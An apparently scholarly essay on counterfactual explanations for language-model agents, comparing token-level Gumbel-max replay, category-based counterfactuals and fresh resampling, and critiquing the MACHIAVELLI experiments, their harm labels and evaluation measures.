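*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) treats each value of the noise as the label of a complete function from situations to outcomes. For our agent, such a function is a plan that fixes one option for the bear scene and one for the lion scene. Each scene has three options, so there are nine plans. Every sampler assigns a probability to each plan, but we can learn from reruns only the total probability of each option within a scene, which is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with the bear, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 with the lion.

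The totals only loosely constrain the probability of any single plan. For example, "option 2 both times" can have any probability from 0 to 0.4. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of hiding from the bear, gives a probability between 0 and 0.80 that the agent that hid would have faced the lion. All three answers in the table fall in this range, with replay's at the top.

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, describe the same freedom as a choice of how the noise in one situation depends on the noise in another. If the two are independent, the agent's choice in the bear scene gives no information about its choice in the lion scene. "Option 2 both times" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the agent that hid faces the lion with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.40. Beckers's simple semantics has no noise terms, but it gives the same probabilities as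 a structural causal model with separate noise for every prompt. The dispute is therefore about whether to link the noise in the two scenes by option number, by meaning, or not at all. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) points out that someone who only wants to simulate a system can ignore this question, because the simulated behaviour is the same in each case.

The range is widest for rare actions. If an agent kills with probability 0.01 in the observed scene and 0.02 in the changed one, reruns are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that an agent that killed in the observed scene would also have killed in the changed one, so any definite answer comes entirely from the assumption.

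### Changing nothing

Suppose the changed situation is the same as the observed one, so that s′ = s. What would the agent that hid from the bear have done if it had met the same bear?

When the prompt is unchanged, token-level inference returns option 2 with certainty, because it infers only noise that produces option 2. Beckers's semantics does too, because the same causes keep their observed effect. A plain rerun returns option 2 only half the time. The formula P(a′ | s′) therefore answers a counterfactual question only if the prompt has changed.

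Under the category method, the agent would certainly have been cautious again, but it might not have hidden. The method divides the probability between the cautious options in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 0.625 to hiding and 0.375 to running. This result illustrates Pona and colleagues' point that their method infers outcomes for a group of actions rather than for an individual one. With separate categories for hiding and running, the agent would certainly have hidden, though in a free-text game it might still have typed a different command.

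Beckers's semantics passes the test, but the probability it gives for the observed output can drop abruptly when the prompt changes at all. In one of his examples, a model has 1,000 equally likely outputs whatever the prompt. If the prompt stays the same, the observed output recurs with certainty. If the prompt changes without affecting any of the probabilities, the output recurs one time in a thousand, whereas under counterfactual stability it still recurs with certainty. For our agent, Beckers's semantics implies that adding a comma to the bear scene would lower the probability of hiding again from 1 to 0.5. Beckers could reply that a new prompt means a new draw, but most people who ask what a comma would have changed expect to hear that it would have changed nothing.

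The test also includes a baseline, a plain rerun, in which the agent faces the bear with probability 0.20 and the lion with probability 0.40, a rise of 0.20. The probability rises from 0 to 0.25 under the category method and from 0 to 0.80 under token-level inference. The plain rerun and the category method therefore give nearly the same estimate of the new scene's effect.

### Averaging over what might have happened

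Pona and colleagues require that counterfactual distributions average out to the interventional one, and prove that theirs do. The simple semantics trivially meets this requirement when the prompt changes, because its result does not depend on the observed choice. Gumbel-max meets it because the same plans produce both scenes' totals. For option 2, only agents that hid can face the lion, so the average is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. For option 1, it is 0.2 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.20, which leaves 0.40 for option 3.

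Beckers offers another way to use stability, without noise. The method uses a selection function to list the outcomes still allowed after an observation, then conditions the fresh-run distribution on that list. For stability, the list contains the observed option and every option whose probability rose relative to the observed option's. Changing the bear to the lion multiplies the options' probabilities by 1, 0.8 and 1.33, which gives the following results.

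| Choice with the bear | Allowed with the lion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (probability 0.2) | 1, 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Option 2 (probability 0.5) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Option 3 (probability 0.3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Fresh run | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The selection function gives option 2, facing the lion, an average probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4. It removes option 2 for agents that faced the bear or ran, but for agents that hid, it leaves the probability at 0.40 instead of raising it to 0.80. If 1,000 agents played the bear scene, the function would imply that about 200 of them would have faced the lion, but about 400 of 1,000 agents do so when we run the lion scene.

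The same thing happens if a selection function allows only actions of the observed category. The agent that hid would then never face the lion, and option 2 would again average 0.2. Abstract counterfactuals avoid this because they let some cautious agents become bold when boldness becomes more likely.

Beckers presents selection functions as deliberate biases for particular purposes. Answers used for those purposes need not average out, but then they are not forecasts of what the agents would have done.

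### How much stability settles

Together, stability and averaging fix the probability that the agent that hid would hide again at 0.80, but they do not determine how the remaining 0.20 is split between options 1 and 3. In one model that satisfies both conditions, agents that faced the bear always pick option 1 again, and the whole 0.20 goes to option 3. In another, half the agents that faced the bear switch to option 3, and the whole 0.20 goes to option 1. The Gumbel-max rule, which gives 0.04 to option 1 and 0.16 to option 3, is one of infinitely many models between these two. Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max is the only model that satisfies stability, and Haugh and Singal report that it is not.

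At the level of categories, averaging alone allows the agent to stay cautious with any probability from 0.5 to 0.75, and so to face the lion with a probability from 0.25 to 0.5. Under stability, the probability of staying cautious is 0.75. Knowing only that the agent was cautious gives a narrower range than knowing its option number, which gave 0 to 0.80, because caution is common in both scenes. For a rare category, the range would be wide again.

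Lally and colleagues use an example to show how much assuming Gumbel noise can narrow a counterfactual answer. Outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the observed situation and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 in the changed one. Outcome 1 occurred but is now impossible. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of outcome 2 can be anything from 0 to 1, whereas Gumbel-max gives 0.65.

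They then assume counterfactual monotonicity, which means that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the changed situation, and that an outcome that was possible but did not occur never becomes more likely. Outcomes 0 and 2 can then have at most their ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Since these add up to 1, the counterfactual probability of outcome 2 is exactly 0.6.

Beckers uses this example against Gumbel-max. His semantics also gives 0.60, and he argues that nothing in the observation justifies the extra 0.05. Stability does not require this increase, since stability and averaging together allow anything from 0 to 0.75. But his semantics would conflict with stability if outcome 2 had occurred, because stability would then require outcome 2 to recur with certainty, while a fresh run would repeat it with probability 0.60.

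Monotonicity also causes a problem in text-based games when it is applied to option numbers. It rules out the category answer, because observing option 2 could not lower that option's probability from 0.40 to 0.25. Lally and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which a state is the same however the agent reached it, whereas the meaning of an option number depends on the menu. A later paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), keeps both assumptions because without them the bounds are loose or trivial and get worse over several steps. One can also keep them in a menu game, but only after replacing option numbers with labels that mean the same thing in both scenes.

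Even then, stability can permit changes that we can rule out from what we know about the subject. In Haugh and Singal's example, patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose we know that the treatment never harms anyone. For a patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment, stability still permits "bad" with treatment, because "better" has become less likely relative to "bad". The Gumbel-max rule gives this change a probability of 0.06. Haugh and Singal therefore let users add the rule that a better treatment never worsens an individual outcome. A comparable rule for a game might be that an agent that fought a bear would not have run from a deer.

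### Whether closeness helps an explanation

Beckers's main practical objection is that stability pulls the answer towards the observed output, which makes it harder to find small changes to the prompt that lead to a very different output. He thinks stability suits some purposes but not explanation. Chatzi and colleagues also acknowledge that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. It clearly suits McNichols and colleagues, who want a rewritten student text to resemble the original.

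The objection is weaker than it looks when the menu stays the same. For example, if neither of the two single-word edits from the bear scene makes any option other than hiding less likely, stability fixes the probability that the agent does something else at (0.5 − q)/0.5, where q is the new probability of hiding.

| Edit | Hides after the edit | Fresh run differs from the observed choice | Replay differs |
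|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "woods" to "forest" | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| "bear" to "deer" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Replay makes a different output less likely, but it also removes the differences that come from chance alone. A search that accepted any edit after which a fresh run usually differs from the observed one would wrongly accept "forest". Comparing fresh runs of the original and edited prompts avoids this mistake and ranks the edits in the same order as replay. Neither method therefore has much advantage in principle for finding the word that mattered, and resampling is easier to do.

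Closeness causes problems when the menu changes. A search for edits that change the token would miss the lion, because the agent would probably write "2" again.

Beckers also sketches a selection function for explanations. It allows an output y′ under the new prompt x′ only if

d(y′, y) / d(x′, x) ≥ ε and P(y′ | x′) ≥ P(y | x)

where d measures distance and the threshold ε is greater than 1. The new output must differ from the old one by more than the prompts differ, and it must be at least as likely as the old one was. The proposal still needs work. The observed output is at distance zero from itself, so the rule excludes it, while Beckers's general definition requires every selection to include it. In the lion scene no option qualifies, since none reaches the 0.5 that hiding had with the bear. If an agent walked past a deer with probability 0.6, that action could qualify, and if it were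 the only one to do so, conditioning would make it certain. The rule can therefore serve to pick out candidate explanations, but its probabilities say nothing about how the agent would usually behave.

Some questions cannot be answered with a change in averages. Haugh and Singal imagine a court that must decide whether a woman who died of breast cancer would have lived if her insurer had not refused to pay for scans. A patient who dies soon after the refusal probably had a more aggressive cancer than one who dies years later, so the scans were less likely to save her. If the court ignored what happened to her, it would be answering a question about patients in general. Similarly, Chatzi and colleagues ask what a language model would have written with everything else equal, including the sampler's state.

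The analogy is limited because the aggressiveness of a cancer is a real property that lasts from one scan to the next, while a language model's sampling noise is drawn fresh for each token. Once the model and the prompt are known, nothing else about the agent persists. Carrying the noise over makes the question precise, but the noise doesn't represent a hidden fact about the agent as it does about the patient in the medical case.

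### Which question each answer suits

One should resample to find out how a model behaves with a lion, or which change would stop it from hiding. The 0.40 is a testable prediction, and it requires no assumption about how the noise in the two scenes is related.

Replay shows only what this run would have produced if one thing had changed and the random numbers had stayed the same. This is useful for debugging, for comparing a model before and after an edit to its weights, and for games in which the options keep their numbers and meanings. With recorded noise, the result is exact for that sampler. In the lion example, the 0.80 is correct for a Gumbel-max sampler but describes the agent's behavior poorly, because reordering the menu would change that figure.

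The category method suits someone who describes the play as cautious and asks how a cautious play would have continued elsewhere. Its result of 0.25 depends on that description and on the assumption that caution carries over as far as the two scenes' probabilities allow. If blame or a safety decision depends on the answer, it is better to report the whole range from 0.25 to 0.50, which holds for any way of linking caution in the two scenes.

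## Do the experiments favour meaning over tokens?

Pona and colleagues compared abstract and token-level counterfactuals on MACHIAVELLI and two writing tasks, and report that the abstract ones "consistently outperform" the token-level ones. Their results show that replaying token noise often fails to preserve meaning. The evidence that the abstract counterfactuals are correct is much weaker, because every measure in the comparison gives higher scores for some kind of similarity.

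### Four pairs of game scenes

In the MACHIAVELLI experiment, OLMo-1B chose among numbered options, and the benchmark's moral labels served as categories. In the main example, the agent picked option 0, which led to physical harm. In the changed scene, token-level inference raised the probability of "0", even though 0 now stood for a different action. The abstract counterfactual raised the probabilities of the options that led to physical harm. Three other pairs of scenes use the labels for manipulation, physical harm and killing.

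Pona and colleagues give no totals for the game. They say they present only illustrative cases because the game is deterministic, but determinism should make counting easier. With fixed labels and exact softmax probabilities, a program could score thousands of scene pairs without sampling. A few chosen pairs can't show how often option numbers are misleading. If two menus each list four options, and the one harmful option is placed at random in each, it has the same number in both a quarter of the time. In those pairs, token-level inference would also make harm more likely.

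The main example has another weakness. The changed menu has an option 3, which the observed menu lacks. For such extra options, the researchers set the Gumbel noise to 0, and when the changed menu was shorter, they dropped the surplus noise values. Dropping values does no harm, but a fixed 0 puts a new option at a disadvantage, since Gumbel noise is above 0 about 63% of the time. Suppose the model gives the new option probability q. The largest total among the other options follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by log(1 − q). Averaged over everything the agent might have done in the observed scene, the new option therefore wins with probability

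exp(−(1 − q)/q)

An option with q = 0.25 would win only 5% of the time (this calculation is not in the paper). The padded version therefore no longer matches the model's real behaviour on average, so part of the contrast in such scenes may come from the padding. Drawing fresh noise for the new option would have avoided the problem.

### Biographies and Reddit comments

All the aggregate figures come from the writing tasks. In the first, the researchers used a method called MiMiC to steer GPT2-XL from writing about men to writing about women. MiMiC transforms the model's internal representations of men's biographies so that they have the same mean and covariance as its representations of women's biographies. For each of 250 biographies, the model received the first eight tokens and wrote the rest. The category was either one of 28 professions, assigned by the trained classifier, or a topic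 discovered by GPT-4o mini. Ideally, steering would change the person's gender without changing their profession.

In the second task, GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2-1B continued Reddit comments. The researchers replaced the last token of the prompt with the model's most probable alternative. The category was an emotion or a discovered topic.

They used three measures:

- **Category change rate** is the share of cases in which the most probable category of the counterfactual texts differs from the observed one. The program averages the classifier's probabilities over the counterfactual samples and picks the category with the highest average. Lower is better.
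- **Probability increase rate** is the share of cases in which the observed category is more probable in the counterfactual samples than in fresh samples from the changed situation. Higher is better.
- **Semantic tightness** is the average similarity between counterfactual samples for the same observed text. A separate model turns each text a_i into a list of numbers e_i, its embedding, and the score for n samples is (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j cos(e_i, e_j). The paper reports how often the abstract method scores higher.

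| Task and model | Categories | Change rate, abstract | Change rate, token-level | Increase rate, abstract | Increase rate, token-level | Abstract samples more similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Professions | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Discovered | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Reddit, GPT2-XL | Emotions | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
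| Reddit, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reddit, GPT2-XL | Discovered | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Reddit, Llama-3.2-1B | Discovered | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

Chance does not explain these gaps. With 250 biographies, the 95% margins are about ±0.02 for the change rate of 0.04 and ±0.06 for the rate of 0.40. The paired t-statistics for semantic tightness in the biographies are 10.95 with professions and 13.04 with discovered topics, which for 250 pairs correspond to average differences of about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations.

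In one example of such a change, the prompt introduces a "traditional reporter" from New Jersey. In the observed text, he writes for the *News of the World* and founds a news website. After steering, the token-level counterfactual keeps the first two words after the prompt, "native went", but describes a woman who attends Boston College and USC and then earns a law degree. The classifier labels this text "Attorney". The abstract counterfactual describes a Ms. Williams, who reports for public television, and the classifier labels it "Journalist".

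However, the token-level text later describes the woman as managing editor of a weekly column and a contributor to the Huffington Post. Many readers would call her a journalist with a law degree, so the recorded change of profession may be the classifier's mistake. The prompt already calls the person a reporter, so a fresh run of the steered model might well have produced a journalist too.

### What a perfect score would mean

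A program that answered every "what if" question by returning the observed text unchanged would score almost perfectly on all three measures, even though it ignored the changed situation. Its output would always keep the observed category, so that category would be more probable than in fresh samples, unless those always had it too. All its counterfactual samples would also be identical.

Pona and colleagues also ran a check that would expose this program. They worried that holding the profession fixed might undo the steering and bring back biographies of men, so they counted how many counterfactual texts contained only male pronouns, only female pronouns, both or neither. The distributions were similar for the two methods, so the abstract method's consistency did not come from undoing the change of gender.

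A slightly better program could also pass by sampling from the steered model and keeping only the texts that the classifier assigns to the observed profession. Its change rate would be 0, lower than that of the abstract method, and its pronouns would mostly be female. But in the lion scene, this kind of selection by category halved the overall probability of facing the animal, from 0.4 to 0.2. The measures would thus rank a method that misrepresents the model's overall behaviour above one that does not.

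The increase rate is also a nearly circular test of the abstract method. If Gumbel noise determines the category, observing a category can never make it less likely, for the same reason that observing a token cannot. An exact calculation would therefore score 1, apart from ties. The 0.98 for biographies mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The 0.75 for Llama with discovered topics probably reflects estimation errors, or topics that occur only in the original texts.

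A change rate of 0 is also not always the right target. If a Reddit comment begins "This makes me so happy" and the edit turns "happy" into "angry", a good counterfactual should usually change the emotion. We can't tell whether a change rate of 0.02 is too high or too low without knowing how often the edits in the experiment should have changed the category.

Semantic tightness is a more independent measure, because the embedding model was not used to assign the categories. But texts about the same profession naturally resemble one another, and counterfactuals can be similar without being accurate. If an agent would hide from the lion half the time and run half the time, its counterfactuals should vary. A method that always returned "hide" would score higher on tightness than an accurate method, despite being wrong half the time.

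The figures for the token-level method are more informative, because nothing in that method forces it to keep a profession or an emotion. In the two tests with discovered topics on Reddit, the observed topic became more probable in only 48% and 47% of cases, close to the half one would expect if the inferred noise carried no information about the topic. The noise in these tests seems to have preserved little or nothing of what the comment was about, which supports the objection to token-level counterfactuals in free text.

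The increase rate compares both methods with fresh samples, the answer that Beckers defends, but the tables give no change rate for fresh samples. That baseline could matter a great deal. Suppose 65% of Reddit continuations were "neutral" before and after the edit. If "neutral" were the most probable category for every prompt, fresh samples would have a change rate of 0.35 without using the observed text, which is about the rate of the token-level method with emotion labels.

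### Categories that are too coarse, too fine or wrong

Pona and colleagues write that a category must depend on the action and the situation, and that there should be neither too few categories nor too many. Their measures can't be used to determine the right number. With a single category for all texts, every method has a change rate of 0, but the explanation is uninformative. With very fine categories, such as "journalist on public television in California", even a sensible counterfactual will often fall outside the observed category. The rate of 0.27 for discovered topics on Reddit, compared with 0.02 for emotions, may therefore reflect the fineness of the categories as much as the quality of the counterfactuals.

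The absence of a MACHIAVELLI label is a coarse category. "No physical harm" covers greeting a guard, bribing him and stealing his keys. If the agent stole the keys, a counterfactual based on this category predicts only that it would probably not have hurt anyone in the changed scene. The counterfactual gives theft no more weight than any other option in the category.

A wrong category is harder to notice. Suppose an agent hits a guard to free a friend, and in the changed scene it can rob a merchant by force or help the friend escape through a window. If the category is "physical harm", the counterfactual makes robbing the merchant more likely. If it is "helps the friend", the counterfactual makes helping the friend escape more likely. Both explanations keep their category and would do well on the measures, but they give opposite accounts of the agent.

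Errors in a trained classifier are hidden in the same way. The emotion classifier, which has an F1 score of 0.63, both selects the counterfactual texts and checks whether the emotion stayed the same. If it misclassifies sarcasm as gratitude, the method will favour sarcastic texts after a grateful comment, and the classifier will label the emotion as unchanged. Checking the texts with a second classifier, trained on different data, would reveal some of these errors.

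### How reliable the MACHIAVELLI labels are

*Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, an account of re-implementing the benchmark, reports that a language model wrote the fixed labels for the game scenes and that the benchmark's creators found they correlated well with human labels. A good correlation over whole games is enough to compare agents by their total scores. But a counterfactual explanation can depend on one label in one scene, where an error does not average out.

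*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model called Jev could recognise misbehaviour from a MACHIAVELLI scene and two of its options. The researchers audited the labels of 44 benchmarks and found that all four of their MACHIAVELLI tests depended on annotations missing from the text Jev received. If an agent causes harm it could not foresee, that doesn't show it was willing to hurt anyone, so there is little reason to carry a label based on such harm over to another scene.

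The option texts are still useful, though. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on scenes and options from one set of games and tested them on others. The physical-harm classifier found 96% of the harmful options, with an F1 score of 0.613. This implies a precision of about 0.45, so a little under half of the options it flagged carried the label. For killing, the F1 score was 0.203 and the implied precision 0.11, and for unfairness they were 0.026 and about 0.01. Someone who applied such classifiers to a game without labels would mostly be explaining false alarms for the rarer categories.

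Mujtaba and colleagues note that in some scenes every option involves a violation. The observed label then gives no information about the agent. If every option in the observed scene leads to physical harm, the harm has probability p = 1, and the formula min(1, q/p) sensibly gives q, the probability of harm in a fresh run. But the label is misleading when the only alternative to violence is a worse deed. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) makes a similar point about betrayal, which may sometimes have been the more ethical option available.

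Labels can also exclude one another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from one kind of violation, killing and physical harm tended to rise as deception and spying fell, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that lying is a milder alternative to violence in many scenes. In such a scene, a counterfactual that makes violence more likely makes deception less likely, even if the agent was both violent and deceptive in the observed play.

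Relabelling a sample of scenes by hand would show how common outright errors are. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), academic philosophers relabelled a sample of prompts from *ETHICS*, a separate dataset of moral judgements, and disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels in 19% of the prompt pairs. If MACHIAVELLI's labels were wrong independently at that rate, both labels in a pair of scenes would be right only about 66% of the time. MACHIAVELLI's actual error rate may be much lower or higher.

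### When the agent may be choosing at random

A model as small as OLMo-1B may not understand a menu well enough for its choice to express caution or aggression. Mujtaba and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, which is several times larger, play ten MACHIAVELLI games, and it scored close to a player choosing at random. It earned 12.84% of the available points, compared with 11.98% for the random player, and its score for violations was 103.58, compared with 100 for the random player.

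Newer models also have violation scores near 100. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* page, part of a public collection of AI tests, gives results from June 2026 on all 30 test games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.1 for violations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 95.0, and a small Qwen model scored 93.5. According to *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, each model played each game only once. Sonnet's game score was 134.4, against 100 for random play, so it was clearly pursuing the achievements to some extent. A violation score near 100 therefore does not prove that a model chooses at random.

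The category method is badly wrong for an agent that does choose at random. Suppose each of two scenes has four options, one of them harmful, and the agent picks each option with probability 0.25. If it picked the harmful one in the first scene, the formula gives min(1, 0.25/0.25) = 1, meaning that it would certainly have done harm in the second. But the agent has no tendency towards harm, and its first choice was due to chance. Token-level inference makes the same kind of error when it implies that the agent would certainly have picked the same number again.

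### A test that could decide

No replication of the experiments by Pona and colleagues appears to have come out by October 2026. Repeating them with larger models would help, but it would not remove the circularity. A new test could measure an explanation's *robustness* to irrelevant changes without knowing the true counterfactual. For each of hundreds of randomly chosen scene pairs, it would shuffle the options in both menus many times, since an account of what the agent meant should not change with the order of the menu. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the change rate from 0.40 to 0.30 would require about 350 scene pairs per method. Pairs from the same game have much in common, so the true number would be higher.

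The labels used for scoring should not also be used to produce the counterfactual. If the method carries over "physical harm", for example, people could judge whether the chosen actions are equally risky, selfish or loyal. They should not know which method produced which action. *ANIMASK* (2026), which studies role play in simulated story worlds, uses a suitable procedure in which annotators label shuffled actions from models with and without an assigned persona, without being told which are which.

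Testing whether the observed action helps to predict anything is harder. The action can help only if the forecaster does not already know which agent is playing.

One could therefore use a pool of agents that differ in their instructions or training. The researcher draws one at random, shows its choice in the bear scene but not its identity, and runs the same agent in the lion scene. Suppose half the agents are always cautious with the bear and are cautious with the lion 90% of the time, while for the other half the figures are 60% and 30%. Over the whole pool, caution has probability 0.8 with the bear and 0.6 with the lion, as in the running example. Among agents that were cautious with the bear, the share that are cautious with the lion is

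(0.5 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.675

This value, 0.675, is halfway between the 0.60 predicted without the observation and the 0.75 predicted by the category method. If the agents were more alike, the observation would matter less and 0.60 would be closer, whereas 0.75 could be closer if they differed more. The test could therefore favour either prediction, unlike the three measures in the paper.

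A new test should let the agent finish its reply and count unusable answers separately. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* reports that Claude Haiku usually began with a remark about needing to think, despite instructions to output only a number, so the probabilities of the first token would not show its actual choice. The original MACHIAVELLI program picks an option at random when a reply contains no number, which would add noise to any comparison. A method could also return several candidates with a stated reliability instead of a single answer, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* does for agents that control networks. One could then check how often the agent's actual choice was among them.

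The evaluation by Pona and colleagues did not include human participants, but the same design would work with them. Participants could see an agent's choice in the bear scene with one kind of explanation, then estimate how likely the agent is to pick each option in the lion scene. Their forecasts matter more than how convincing they find the explanation, since "it was being cautious" sounds plausible even for an agent that chose at random. Each forecast can be scored by its squared difference from the true probability. If an agent is known to face the lion with probability 0.40, a participant who adopts the category method's 0.25 has an error of 0.0225, and one who adopts token-level replay's 0.80 has an error of 0.16. In this example the category explanation would mislead people less than the token-level one, but they would do better than with either if they saw a few fresh runs with a lion.

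## What follows from an action, and how two agents compare

Even if we can predict that an agent would have faced the lion, we still don't know how the encounter would have ended. A player may want to know whether hiding from the bear lowered the score, and an auditor may want to know whether facing it would have got someone hurt. To find out, we keep the scene the same, change the action, and let the game and the agent continue.

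### Playing on from each possible action

1. Save the game just before the choice, along with the agent's prompt.
2. Force one of the possible actions and show the agent what the game prints.
3. Let the agent play on alone to the end, or for a fixed number of moves. Record its score and the harm labels of the scenes it reaches.
4. Reload the game and repeat this many times for each action, including the one the agent originally took.

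If G_i(a) is the result of the i-th of n continuations after action a, the estimated value of the action is

V(a) = (1/n) Σ_i G_i(a)

and the effect of taking a instead of b is V(a) − V(b). Its standard error is √((s_a² + s_b²)/n), where s_a and s_b are the standard deviations of the results. G can be the final score, or it can be 1 if a harm label occurs and 0 if not. The table shows invented results for the bear scene, with 50 continuations per action.

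| Forced action | Average score | Standard deviation | Continuations with physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face the bear | 14.0 | 10.0 | 30 of 50 |
| Hide (the agent's choice) | 11.0 | 5.0 | 5 of 50 |
| Run | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6 of 50 |

Facing the bear earned 3.0 more points on average than hiding, but the 95% margin is ±3.1, so this difference could be chance. Facing the bear also clearly increased harm, by 50 percentage points with a margin of ±16. Hiding earned 3.0 more points than running, with a margin of only ±2.2 because the scores varied less.

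The effect of hiding depends on what it is compared with. Compared with facing the bear, hiding lowered the risk of harm by 50 percentage points. If the agent had chosen again with its usual probabilities, the risk would have been 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.206, only about 11 points higher than after hiding.

A free-text game doesn't list the actions an agent could take. An experimenter can choose alternatives from Jericho's list of commands that change the game's state, or sample commands from the agent and force one from each category. The amount of computation grows quickly with either method. Testing every move of a 100-move game, with three actions per move and 50 continuations per action, takes about 750,000 moves.

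### Why the original action needs replaying too

Researchers already use such replays to study agents that work with software tools. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses them to grade diagnoses of failed runs. A model names one step and a replacement action. The program resets the environment to just before that step and executes the replacement, and the agent then continues without further intervention. The grade is the fraction of replays in which the agent completes the task.

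The fair comparison for a replacement action is with fresh continuations from the original action, as in Mahale's four-step run. If the agent succeeds in 60% of replays after the replacement and in 55% after its original action, its first failure was mostly bad luck. The same comparison is needed for *CausalFlow* (2026), which looks for steps whose replacement turns failure into success.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) compares the observed run with a continuation from one sampled alternative. In one case, a software agent's edit passed the tests and the alternative failed them, so the edit received a credit of 1 − 0 = 1. If two edits each led to success half the time, half of the comparisons would still give a credit of +1 or −1. These errors can average out over many examples when the credits are used to train a model, but explaining one move requires more continuations.

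A forced action can also contradict the agent's written reasoning. If we make the agent face the bear but leave "I had better hide" in the prompt, the agent continues from that contradiction. *ToolAnchor* (2026) avoids this by replacing the thought along with the action and keeping the earlier history unchanged.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an example from the text game ALFWorld. The task was to put a soap bottle in the toilet, but the agent took a spray bottle from a cabinet. After a return to the step where it opened that cabinet, the agent went to a countertop it had not yet visited and found the soap bottle. The aim was to rescue the run, so the agent kept its written reflection on the failure. The second attempt therefore differed from the first in what the agent knew as well as what it did. To explain the failure, one would also have to play on from the same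 point without the reflection.

### When the game itself is random

MACHIAVELLI's games are deterministic, but in Zork, for example, chance helps decide fights. To estimate the usual consequences of an action, we can let the game draw new random numbers in every continuation. But we must keep the game's noise, U^S in the earlier equations, the same if we want to know what would have happened in this particular play.

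An experimenter with access to the game's random number generator can save and restore its state, but this can go wrong when actions use different amounts of randomness. If a fight uses three random numbers and hiding uses one, replacing the fight with hiding gives every later event a number that was originally used for something else. A safer design gives each kind of event its own sequence of numbers, indexed by turn.

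Someone who has only a record of the play must infer the noise. Suppose the game rolls a die when the bear approaches. A player who hides is safe on a roll of 1 to 4, and a player who runs is safe on 1 to 3. If the agent hid and was safe, the roll was 1 to 4, so running would have worked with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. This assumes that both actions use the same roll, which one can check in the game's code.

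### Inferring the noise of a network

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone combine both kinds of noise in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*. An operator asks a Llama 3 8B agent to configure a 5G base station. The agent writes the settings, the network returns data throughput and delay measurements, and the model summarises them in a report. Afterwards, the operator asks what would have happened with a different request.

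The researchers record the Gumbel noise behind the agent's tokens, but they must infer the network's noise. To do this, they run a simulator many times with random settings and known noise, then train a neural network to predict that noise from the settings and measurements. To answer a "what if" question, they reuse the agent's recorded noise with the new request, run the simulator with the new settings and a sample of the inferred noise, and have the model write a new report.

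The experiments used a detailed simulation as the "real" network, so the researchers could rerun it with the new request and the same seed to obtain the true counterfactual. Their own simulator was a simplified version with a less realistic radio channel. They compared three estimates with the true counterfactual in 100 test cases.

| Estimate | Throughput error | Delay error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded agent noise, inferred network noise | 0.15 | 0.35 |
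| Fresh run of the detailed network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Fresh run of the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A simplified simulator with inferred noise therefore came closer to the truth than a new run of the network. GPT-4 also judged the first method's report the closest match to the true one in 92% of cases.

The test defines the truth as the outcome with the same seed, which puts a fresh run at a disadvantage. Fresh runs would be the right method for an operator who wants to know how the network usually responds. The comparison also does not separate the benefit of inferring the network's noise from the benefit of replaying the agent's noise.

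Errors fell as the researchers made the simulator more realistic. Some error remained even when the simulator had the same dynamics as the detailed network, because the inferred noise is only an estimate. A researcher working with a text game can avoid the error that comes from the simulator by running the original program.

### Sets of possible outcomes

Each draw of the inferred noise gives one possible report. Farzaneh and his co-authors repeat the procedure to produce a set of reports that should contain at least one adequate description of the true counterfactual. The program keeps a new report if its likelihood is high enough and it is not too similar to those already kept, and stops once the best report in the set is good enough.

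Three thresholds control these decisions. To choose them, the researchers use 150 cases with known true counterfactuals and count how often each choice of thresholds gives a set with no adequate report. For N failures in n cases and a tolerated failure rate ε, they compute

p = Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(n, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^{n−k}

which is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were ε. They accept only thresholds with a small enough p, after a correction for testing many of them. With 150 cases and ε = 0.2, a single choice of thresholds would pass at the 5% level with at most 21 failures, although a rate of 0.2 would give 30 on average (this calculation is not in the paper).

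The guarantee is

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

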